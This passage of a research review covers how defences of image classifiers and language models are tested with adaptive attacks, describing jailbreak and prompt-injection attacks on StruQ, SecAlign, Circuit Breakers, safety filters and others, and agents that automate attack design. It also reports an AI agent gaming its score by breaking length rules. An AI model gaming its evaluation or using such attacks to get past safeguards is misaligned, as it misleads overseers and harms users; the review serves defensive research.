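Small grading errors also add up over many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, and a search makes 50 attempts on each input. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

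$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

A perfect defence would then appear to fail on nearly two thirds of inputs. In practice the figure would probably be lower because a grader's errors tend to repeat, but counting the best attack on each input still makes it more important to check the grader's verdicts. Authors should read a sample of the attacks graded as failures as well as the successes, because reading only the successes won't reveal attacks that the grader missed.

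### What recent papers call adaptive

Papers now use the word "adaptive" for very different amounts of effort. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) presents a filter for systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. The filter splits the documents into short passages and keeps those most relevant to the question and most similar to one another, which should remove planted instructions about something else. With the filter in place, five kinds of fixed attack on Llama-3.1-70B had an average success rate of 0.55% for short documents and 0.43% for long ones.

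The adaptive test assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm and all its settings. It used a single hand-designed attack, which plants two passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends of the document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on short documents and 23.20% on long ones. It targets the way the filter works, and it uncovered a weakness that the fixed attacks had missed. But nobody revised the attack after seeing the results, so we don't know how much better a revised version would have done.

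He and colleagues used six automated methods to rewrite attacks based on the defended agent's behaviour. On Qwen3-4B, these methods raised the highest success rate against existing defences by an average of about 20 percentage points compared with fixed attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average increase was 11.5 points.

The attacker in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues is a language model that adapts to the target's earlier replies, rather than to a design as Phan and colleagues' attacker did. It can change its approach over as many as 15 rounds, while the target has no memory of previous rounds. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0% over all 15.

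*RATION* (2026), which proposes a form of access control for AI agents, combines both approaches. The attacker receives a description of the defence, the user's request and a list of the available tools. One attack has a fixed design, and two others improve over several attempts.

| Evaluation | What the attacker has to go on | How the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | The algorithm and all its settings | It doesn't: one design, made by hand |
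| He and colleagues | All technical details except secret credentials, and the agent's behaviour | Six automated methods revise it |
| Jain and colleagues | The target's earlier replies | A language model revises it over up to 15 rounds |
| *RATION* | A description of the defence | One fixed design, and two methods that revise it |

Knowing the defence doesn't guarantee a strong attack. The fixed attack in *RATION*, designed with the defence in mind, succeeded less often than the benchmark's ordinary attacks, possibly because the benchmark's creators had already improved those attacks against another agent. A reviewer can't tell from the words "adaptive attack" in the abstract whether the authors ran the stronger test or the weaker one.

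Comparisons between defences can also mislead. The *RATION* team optimised its attacks against its own defence and then replayed them on competing ones. It admits that these attacks aren't adapted to the competitors, which may therefore look safer than they are. Phan and colleagues likewise tried their two-passage attack on other defences, and concluded that only MINE was usable under it. Even on their own figures, that seems too strong for short documents, where repeating the user's request after the untrusted text let 16.28% of attacks through and still gave 79.97% correct answers.

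### What the defence costs its users

An attack success rate means little without some measure of usefulness, because a system that refuses everything is perfectly secure. He and colleagues therefore report the share of tasks the agent completes both with and without an attack. They argue that a defence against prompt injection hasn't solved the problem if it stops an attack by abandoning the user's task.

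In Phan and colleagues' adaptive test on short documents, a trained detector called INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, but the system answered only 6.20% of questions correctly, compared with 85.45% with MINE. Without any attack, MINE lowered accuracy only from 92.51% to 92.22% on the one model and set of short documents they tested.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations leave out false positives, where a defence blocks something legitimate. Its example is a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also blocks 40% of legitimate behaviour. If one document in 1,000 contains an attack, this defence would block about 400 harmless documents for each attack it stopped.

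Many detectors have an adjustable threshold, so a single pair of figures doesn't describe them fully. Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how many legitimate inputs the system rejects at each threshold. Otherwise, authors could report security at a strict threshold and usefulness at a lenient one.

### AI agents that write the attacks

The procedure takes time and skill, so critics think reviewers ask too much of small teams. AI agents may now be able to do part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from real research code and 24 from a course that presents the same kind of defence in simplified form. An agent could see the code and had to alter images so that the defended classifier got them wrong. It succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

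The agent worked in four stages. The best model on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, managed a one-step attack on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that it didn't have. When a defence masked its gradients and a simple attack failed, the agent never worked out how to fix the problem, which is the part of the job that makes an attack adaptive.

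These attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and the whole set took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics card. In the ICML version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences. Several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Current models would probably break more, since they are much better programmers.

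*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the harder job of inventing better attack algorithms. An agent received more than 30 published methods and their results, proposed a new one, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety filter from OpenAI. In two separate runs, Claude Opus 4.6 found methods that got 75% and 80% of a set of unseen harmful requests past the filter. The best published method got 48% past it.

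In another experiment, the agents developed their methods on three ordinary models, using a task unrelated to security. The researchers then applied the best methods to Meta SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker had to make the model print a particular word instead of answering a harmless question. On the larger version of the model, the best new methods succeeded every time, while the best published method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

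*Claudini* calls this kind of research an automated form of adaptive attack and proposes it as the minimum test for any new defence. The experiment on the safety filter fits that description fairly well. The one on Meta SecAlign fits it less well because, although the program searched for text that fooled the defended model, nobody had designed the program with that defence in mind. That experiment is closer to AutoAttack, a strong general method that a defence should survive before anyone tries something more specific. Both experiments required access to the model's weights.

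Most of the new methods combined and tuned old ones. Agents did much worse without the library of published attacks, so they may struggle with a defence that calls for a new idea. They also needed supervision. After about 95 attempts at the safety filter, Claude began to improve its score by making its attack text longer than the rules allowed and trying one random starting point after another. These tricks didn't help on requests it hadn't seen, which is a good reason to keep some test cases hidden from the agent.

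Other systems attack through ordinary text, without access to weights. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent writes and revises programs that produce jailbreaks. Access to models cost $116, and the success rate on standard targets was 17 percentage points higher than that of the strongest existing method. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) presents a similar system for prompt injection. It cost about $20 to train, excluding a subscription to Claude Code, the Anthropic coding agent that did much of the work. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which may need 10,000 queries to the target and can cost over $100 for a model such as GPT-5.

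These prices weaken the objection that only large companies can afford adaptive tests. A doctoral student can pay $116, and an agent that runs for a few days could finish within a two-week rebuttal period. But the figures don't include the time researchers need to set up the defence, check the scoring and notice when the agent cheats.

An agent's failure to break a defence is also much weaker evidence than its success. In the earlier example, a reviewer thinks that one new defence in ten is sound. If an agent breaks 37% of unsound defences, a defence that survives it has about a 15% chance of being sound, compared with 53% for one that survives the serious attack in that example. Authors who let an agent do the routine work would therefore still have good reason to attack the defence themselves, starting from what they know about its design.

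## Image-classifier defences broken after publication

The case for adaptive attacks depends partly on the factual claim that defences that stop known attacks usually fail against attacks designed to break them. Image classifiers have the longest record of evidence on this. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published defences and found 30 weaker than their developers had reported.

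### Ten detectors

Some researchers gave up on making classifiers label altered images correctly and tried to detect and reject those images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers to take this approach. They played an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how its developers trained it but doesn't have its weights.

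Three of the detectors were neural networks trained on a fixed set of attacks. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two of them for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained them on attacks from a strong program. The detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of new attacks from the same program when it made no attempt to evade them. But when the program searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, it succeeded every time and changed the images only 10 to 13% more. An attacker without the weights could train a similar detector on different data and attack that. For one of the two defences, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

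Other detectors failed even against attacks that weren't tailored to them. One had caught 99% of attacks made with simple methods, but against a stronger existing attack it caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary images. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use, so part of the problem was that the developers had tested them on weak attacks.

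One detector happened to work on MNIST because attacks tended to slightly change the pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always exactly zero in ordinary MNIST images. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and ordinary images on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have no such border.

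The best of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and measured how much its answers varied. It caught 95% of strong attacks on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They then worked out that the detector's score was hard to optimise, so they replaced that part of the objective with an average over several randomly thinned copies of the network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it had to change the images five times as much as without the defence, though people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

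### Nine defences at ICLR 2018

In the second study, Athalye and colleagues examined every defence accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attackers, except two that came with proofs. One of the nine they examined was a detection method that its developers had not intended as a defence. Their attacks on gradient masking broke six of the nine completely and one partially. The table compares some of the results with the accuracy the developers had measured under their own attacks.

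| Defence | How it works | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Drops pixels or rebuilds the image from pieces of others | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards what a generative model considers likely | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros; adds adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
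| Adversarial training | Trains on attacks regenerated at each step | 46% | 47% |

The developers of random resizing had attacked their own defence using a small, fixed selection of random sizes and positions. They described an attack covering many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients over random choices of size and position, and accuracy fell to zero.

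A reviewer could have spotted a warning sign in the thermometer paper. Attack images made for a different model lowered the classifier's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. A white-box attack has full access to the model and should be the stronger of the two, so this one was probably failing for technical reasons.

The partially broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. The new attack succeeded 45% of the time. In principle, an attacker can choose an altered image that the generative model can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual implementation found the nearest image only approximately, and this imprecision made many attacks fail.

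### The training method that survived

Two of the nine defences held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the stronger one as a minimisation over the weights of a maximum over the allowed changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

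Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum describes an attack, which searches for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ largest. The outer minimum describes training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it. For each image in a batch from CIFAR-10, the program starts at a random nearby point and runs seven steps of PGD against the current weights. It then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the altered images correctly. The weights have changed by the time an image is used again, so the program attacks it afresh.

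With a fixed set of attacks, the developers choose a change $\delta_i$ for each of $n$ training images in advance and solve an easier problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

This formula contains no maximum. Suppose the fixed attacks all darken one corner of the image. The classifier can learn to ignore dark corners without getting any better at handling light ones. Once darkening stopped working, a program that regenerates its attacks would try lightening the corner instead, and the classifier would have to learn to handle that too.

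The other defence that the ICLR study did not break relied partly on stored attacks. Its developers generated attacks on one model and added them to the training data for a second, which otherwise trained on attacks made in a single step. They claimed about 16% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.015. Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70% accuracy at the same limit. The two methods differ in other ways, so stored attacks may not explain the whole gap.

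Regenerating the attacks during training helps only if they come close to maximising the network's loss. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack and a large perturbation limit, it learned to recognise the narrow range of changes that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training for thermometer encoding also regenerated the attacks throughout, but it used an attack that worked poorly against that design, and the resulting network was less robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training.

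On ordinary networks, PGD seems to come close enough to finding the worst possible change to an image. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. This doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change that following gradients would miss. They published their code and invited others to attack their models. Their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 45.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack. After years of better attacks, the public leaderboard RobustBench now lists 44.04% for the method, less than two percentage points lower.

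The method protects only against changes that belong to $\mathcal{S}$. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the changes were slightly larger than those used in training. A classifier trained against small changes to every pixel may also be vulnerable to larger changes to fewer pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten published robust classifiers against changes measured in several ways and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

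Robustness on the training images may not carry over to new ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) plots a training run in which robust accuracy on test images jumps after 100 passes through the data, when the program starts taking smaller training steps, and then falls as training continues. Researchers call this fall robust overfitting. It happens even though the program regenerates its attacks, because the attacks always use the same training images.

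### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

By 2020, most developers had accepted that they needed to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues say that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote, although they describe three of the thirteen papers they examined as having no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. They got past the defences in all thirteen papers, including those that had been tested with adaptive attacks.

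The "circumvented" defences failed to quite different degrees. Eight failed almost completely. Two more, including the only one for speech recognition, could be fooled with changes hardly larger than those needed to fool an undefended model. The last three lost 13 to 20 percentage points of robust accuracy but kept some protection. The table gives five examples.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
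|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer; adds adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines classifiers trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several classifiers to differ in their less likely guesses | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image; adds adversarial training | About 50% | 32% |
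| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the answers | About 57% | 43.9% |

Nearly all of mixup inference's robustness came from how its developers had trained the underlying classifier. That classifier's accuracy under attack was 43.9% with the input blending and 42.5% without it.

Adding a new defence to adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness. On the network used for ME-Net, adversarial training alone gives over 40% accuracy under attack, compared with 32% when combined with ME-Net. Adding k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all the robustness. This defence is designed to make gradients useless, which also weakens the attack that generates the training examples, so the classifier is never trained on the strong attacks it needs to learn from.

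Existing kinds of attack were enough to break some of the thirteen defences. Ensemble diversity had been tested with only ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. They then used a different existing attack on the images that the defence still classified correctly. A reviewer could have found this problem by asking whether the original attack had converged, without suggesting an attack designed for the defence.

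### A good defence with the wrong attack objective

Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defences, asymmetrical adversarial training, to survive. Its developers seemed to have "done everything right" because they had kept the design simple and written an attack specifically for it.

For CIFAR-10, the defence uses an ordinary classifier and ten detectors, one for each class. The dog detector, for example, learns to give high scores to unaltered pictures of dogs and low scores to everything else, including pictures of other things that an attack has altered to raise the detector's score. When the classifier labels an image "dog", the system rejects the image if the dog detector's score is below a threshold. An attacker therefore has to get both a wrong label from the classifier and a high score from the detector for that label.

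Let $z_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$, $h_i$ the score from that class's detector, $f(x')$ the label and $y$ the correct label. The developers' attack tried to maximise

$$L(x',y)=\begin{cases}\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x')-z_y(x') & \text{if } f(x')=y,\\[4pt] \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

While the classifier's label is still correct, the attack pushes the classifier towards a wrong one. Once the label is wrong, the attack raises the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes.

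Tramèr and colleagues saw a flaw in the second line. Suppose an attack has changed the label of a cat picture to "dog", and the system accepts scores above 2. If the dog detector gives −3 and the ship detector gives 1, the attack raises the ship detector's score because it is higher. It may use up its permitted changes getting that score to 5, but the system checks only the dog detector, whose score is still too low, and rejects the image.

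The new attack picks one wrong class, $t$, and sticks to it. It first measures how far the classifier prefers $t$ to every other class:

$$L_t(x') = z_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x').$$

It then maximises

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}L_t(x') & \text{if } L_t(x')<\kappa,\\[4pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive margin that keeps the label from flipping back. Once the classifier says "dog", all remaining effort goes into the dog detector. The team ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result for each image.

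The attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% when the threshold was set to reject 5% of ordinary images. A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. A similar attack reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

The developers had attacked the whole defence with a sound search method, but one line of the objective made the defence look much stronger than it was. The team also suspected a gap in the training, which teaches the detectors for the wrong classes to resist attacks but never teaches the detector for the correct class to recognise an altered image.

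Tramèr and colleagues couldn't prove that 11% and 37% were the true figures. Doubling the number of steps and trying ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence also showed no sign of gradient masking, so they thought a much stronger attack was unlikely.

### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. On CIFAR-10, when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to eight steps, the top-ranked classifier has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. This classifier comes from an ICML 2024 paper and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. An attacker can therefore make it mislabel about a quarter of these small images with changes that people would barely notice.

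The leaderboard's best entry from 2020 scores 65.87%, so progress has slowed since then but not stopped. Nearly all the leading classifiers use adversarial training, with larger networks and more data than Mądry and colleagues used.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modified the leading classifier by adding an operation that removes small variations inside the network. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that used BPDA to get a useful gradient past the added operation reduced it to 73.10%, below the original classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 42.66% for the original classifier and, for the modified one, 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the tailored attack. The differences are small on both datasets.

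*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. The paper mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy is lost in making classifiers robust. Its 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers label an average of 87.5% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% correctly. Part of that gap comes from older or smaller networks. Compared with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, the robust ones are an average of 7.6 points less accurate.

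### Were these defences typical?

Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the thirteen defences at random. They chose papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS that each illustrated a different idea, and if they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. Breaking all thirteen is therefore weaker evidence about such defences in general than it would be with a random sample. In a random sample, if tailored attacks could break a share $p$ of all such defences, the chance of breaking thirteen in a row would be $p^{13}$, which is below 5% unless $p$ is at least 79%.

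*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* states that it reports on every defence its researchers initially selected, whatever the results. This rules out the worst kind of bias, in which researchers attack thirty defences and write up only the thirteen they break, but not a preference for papers that looked vulnerable. The researchers expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, which suggests that they didn't choose only easy targets.

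The ICLR 2018 study gives a better estimate of the failure rate because Athalye and colleagues tested every accepted defence that met their criteria, not a sample. Seven of the nine failed at least partially, but nine is a small number, and all came from one conference in one year. Carlini and Wagner chose their papers by date, which is also hard to manipulate. Individual breaks, such as those of defences that IEEE S&P accepted in 2023 and 2024, are weaker evidence about the rate, since researchers have less reason to publish an attack that fails.

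Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies, so they are not independent. However, the attacks are easy to check because the teams released their code, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study confirmed that the attacks worked. His involvement matters more when generalising to other attackers, because a less experienced team might have broken fewer defences.

A different selection of papers would also have given a lower failure rate. The 2020 study left out most of the papers that simply improve adversarial training, because its selection favoured new ideas. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, 94 of the 98 defences have a best known robust accuracy within half a percentage point of their AutoAttack result. Many of them have probably never been tested with an attack designed for them. But several years of attacks on the basic method have reduced its robust accuracy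 very little, which gives a reviewer some reason to trust a new version that changes only the data or the size of the network. The four exceptions, where stronger attacks lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points, all add an unusual component to the network: two use MeanSparse, one uses k-Winners-Take-All and one uses a layer based on differential equations.

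## Training language models against known jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers made image classifiers lastingly more robust by training them on attacks regenerated at every step. Developers of language models have found this hard to do because good attacks on text take so long to find. GCG, a gradient-based search for words, took over half an hour per test case in the *SecAlign* experiments. Many developers therefore trained their models on attacks prepared beforehand and relied on the resistance carrying over to new ones.

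### StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. The database runs the command because commands and data arrive in the same piece of text. Programmers solved that problem by sending the two separately.

StruQ does something similar for a language model. Ordinary software puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections of the input, with reserved markers between them, and filters out text in the data that could pass for a marker. This achieves little by itself, since the model still reads both sections. StruQ therefore also trains the model to ignore instructions in the data section, using ordinary examples mixed with examples that have an extra instruction there.

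In the team's tests on two models, Llama and Mistral, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks that were not used in training succeeded more often. TAP, in which a language model writes attacks and keeps revising the promising ones, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama, down from 97% without the defence. GCG's success rate fell only from 97% to 58%, and the team said StruQ was not yet fully secure.

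### SecAlign and Meta SecAlign

SecAlign, a later paper whose team included two of StruQ's developers, attributes these failures to StruQ's training objective. StruQ minimises $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, which makes the good reply $y_w$ to an attacked input $x$ more likely. In a classifier with ten labels, making the right label more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. But a language model has so many possible replies that making one more likely may hardly change the probability of the reply the attacker wants.

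SecAlign therefore also trains against the bad reply, $y_l$, which obeys the planted instruction. It uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\pi_\theta$ give the probability of a reply under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the original model. Training has then changed the log-probability of a reply $y$ by

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

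and DPO minimises

$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss falls as the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one. Comparing both with the original model stops the training from changing the model too much.

The SecAlign team attacked its finished models with GCG and two other search programs, giving the attacker full access to the weights. An attack succeeded if it made the reply begin with a particular word. The strongest program succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The figures were 27% and 45% after StruQ training, and 89% and 97% with no defence. The team concluded that its defence "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

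This was a better test than a fixed list of attacks, because the programs searched for weaknesses in the defended model. But they were general-purpose, two of them borrowed from work on jailbreaks, and none was designed specifically to attack SecAlign.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign also made a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, much worse at ordinary tasks. The share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2% after SecAlign training. SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it was the user's own request. Li and colleagues found a similar shortcut when they put two exam questions into one prompt.

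Meta SecAlign places about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data instead. It also trains on the model's own replies rather than an older model's, so that training doesn't change the model's style unnecessarily. The new model completed 84.5% of the tasks, more than the original did, and the team could not fully explain why. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%.

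The GCG attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model and 20.7% on an 8-billion-parameter version. The Meta SecAlign paper acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop jailbreaks without training on particular attacks, an approach they called "attack-agnostic". They reasoned that an attacker can phrase a request in countless ways, but a harmful answer always depends on internal states that represent harmful content. If training disrupts those states, it shouldn't matter how the attacker reached them.

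Let $h_0(x)$ be the list of numbers inside the original model when it processes text $x$, and $h_\theta(x)$ the corresponding list in the model being trained. For harmful text, the training minimises

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x),\, h_\theta(x))\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the training turns the new state away from the old one. In practice, the model breaks off or produces nonsense when it starts to write something harmful. For ordinary text, the training minimises the distance $\lVert h_0(x) - h_\theta(x)\rVert_2$, which keeps the model's normal abilities intact.

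The team tested the method on HarmBench requests, using nine kinds of attack and once with no attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on a Llama model. These averages understate the risk, since an attacker would choose whichever attack works best. The most effective attack on the protected Mistral model was PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack prompt. It succeeded 23.3% of the time.

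The same experiment included R2D2, a version of Mistral whose developers had trained it against GCG. That training helped far less against some other attacks:

| Attack | Ordinary Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |

R2D2's training kept updating its attacks against the current model, as adversarial training does for image models. The trained model resisted GCG well, but PAIR and TAP-T still worked more than half the time. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion broke R2D2 on every request they tried, using random search and a prompt adapted to the model.

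Circuit Breakers did better than R2D2 against most attacks other than GCG. But a month after the paper appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a few simple changes to one of the attacks the developers had used raised its success rate to 100%. This attack alters the numbers that represent the input words, which nobody can do through a chat window, so Schwinn warned that the result might not carry over to realistic jailbreaks.

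### Twelve defences attacked

Nasr and colleagues settled that question for Circuit Breakers in a study that appeared in October 2025 and was later presented at USENIX Security 2026. They also tested eleven other defences. For each defence, they chose an attack they expected to work and, in most cases, ran it on the benchmark the defence's developers had used.

| Family | Defence | Test and attack | Result |
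|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo, evolutionary search | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench, reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench, reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Everyday instructions, reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | AgentDojo, evolutionary search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | AgentDojo, evolutionary search | 90% or more |
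| Filtering | PIGuard | AgentDojo, evolutionary search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Text classification, reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo, evolutionary search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

RPO automatically optimises text to prevent harmful replies and adds it to the prompt. A gradient attack on it succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the untrusted data, on the theory that an injection would distract it. An attacker found wording that passed the check and still made the model do a different task, with over 80% accuracy.

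Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures do not show which defence is best. Getting a harmful answer out of a chatbot with a jailbreak is a different task from making an agent send an email with an injection. The attacks and the underlying models also differ. For example, the evolutionary search beat Spotlighting 99% of the time when Spotlighting protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 47% of the time when it protected GPT-5 Mini.

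The reinforcement-learning attack used a language model without safety training as the attacker. It received the method section of the defence's paper, so it met the strict definition of an adaptive attacker. It had five tries at each test case and saw the reply and a score after each one. The researchers repeated this 32 times per case and used the scores to train the attacker further. Against StruQ, it often succeeded by posing as the system's operator.

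The attacker also learned to exploit the scoring. When the goal was to make a StruQ model print a particular phrase, repeating the phrase many times raised the attacker's score, because language models tend to echo repeated text. A score raised this way doesn't measure how well StruQ separates instructions from data, so the researchers had good reason to check successful attacks manually, as they did.

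### What Meta SecAlign's training achieved

The appendix by Nasr and colleagues gives a fairer picture of Meta SecAlign than the rise from 2% to 96%, because it includes results for the model that Meta SecAlign was built from. It also reports how many queries the search typically needed. The figures below come from the same 80 AgentDojo cases, with no extra defence around the model.

| Model | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
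|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training cut the fixed attack's success rate by 30 percentage points but the search's by only four. It also raised the number of queries the search needed from 14 to 37. That increase might matter if every failed query risked exposing the attacker, but it matters much less for a model whose weights are public, because the attacker can practise on a private copy.

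GPT-5 Mini held up better than Meta SecAlign, even though the researchers had added no defence to it. OpenAI had trained an earlier small model, GPT-4o mini, to give low priority to instructions found in data, and may have done something similar with GPT-5 Mini. The researchers expect that running several searches in parallel would break it too.

They also claim that prompting defences "offer no robustness improvement beyond the undefended model". This seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where adding Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. That is a large difference even with only 80 cases, although results varied a lot between runs.

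### The human attackers

The contest had over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, and shorter attacks scored higher. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

The organisers ran many of the tasks both with and without a defence. With MELON, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Spotlighting, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates depend on who took part and how often they tried, so the rise doesn't show that Spotlighting helps attackers.

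People did much better than the automated search when the organisers pooled everyone's attempts, but this comparison favours the people. Hundreds of participants could attack a scenario independently, while the search ran only once. Among the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios in the comparison, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search's 69%. The other two did worse than the search.

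### Other attackers, other results

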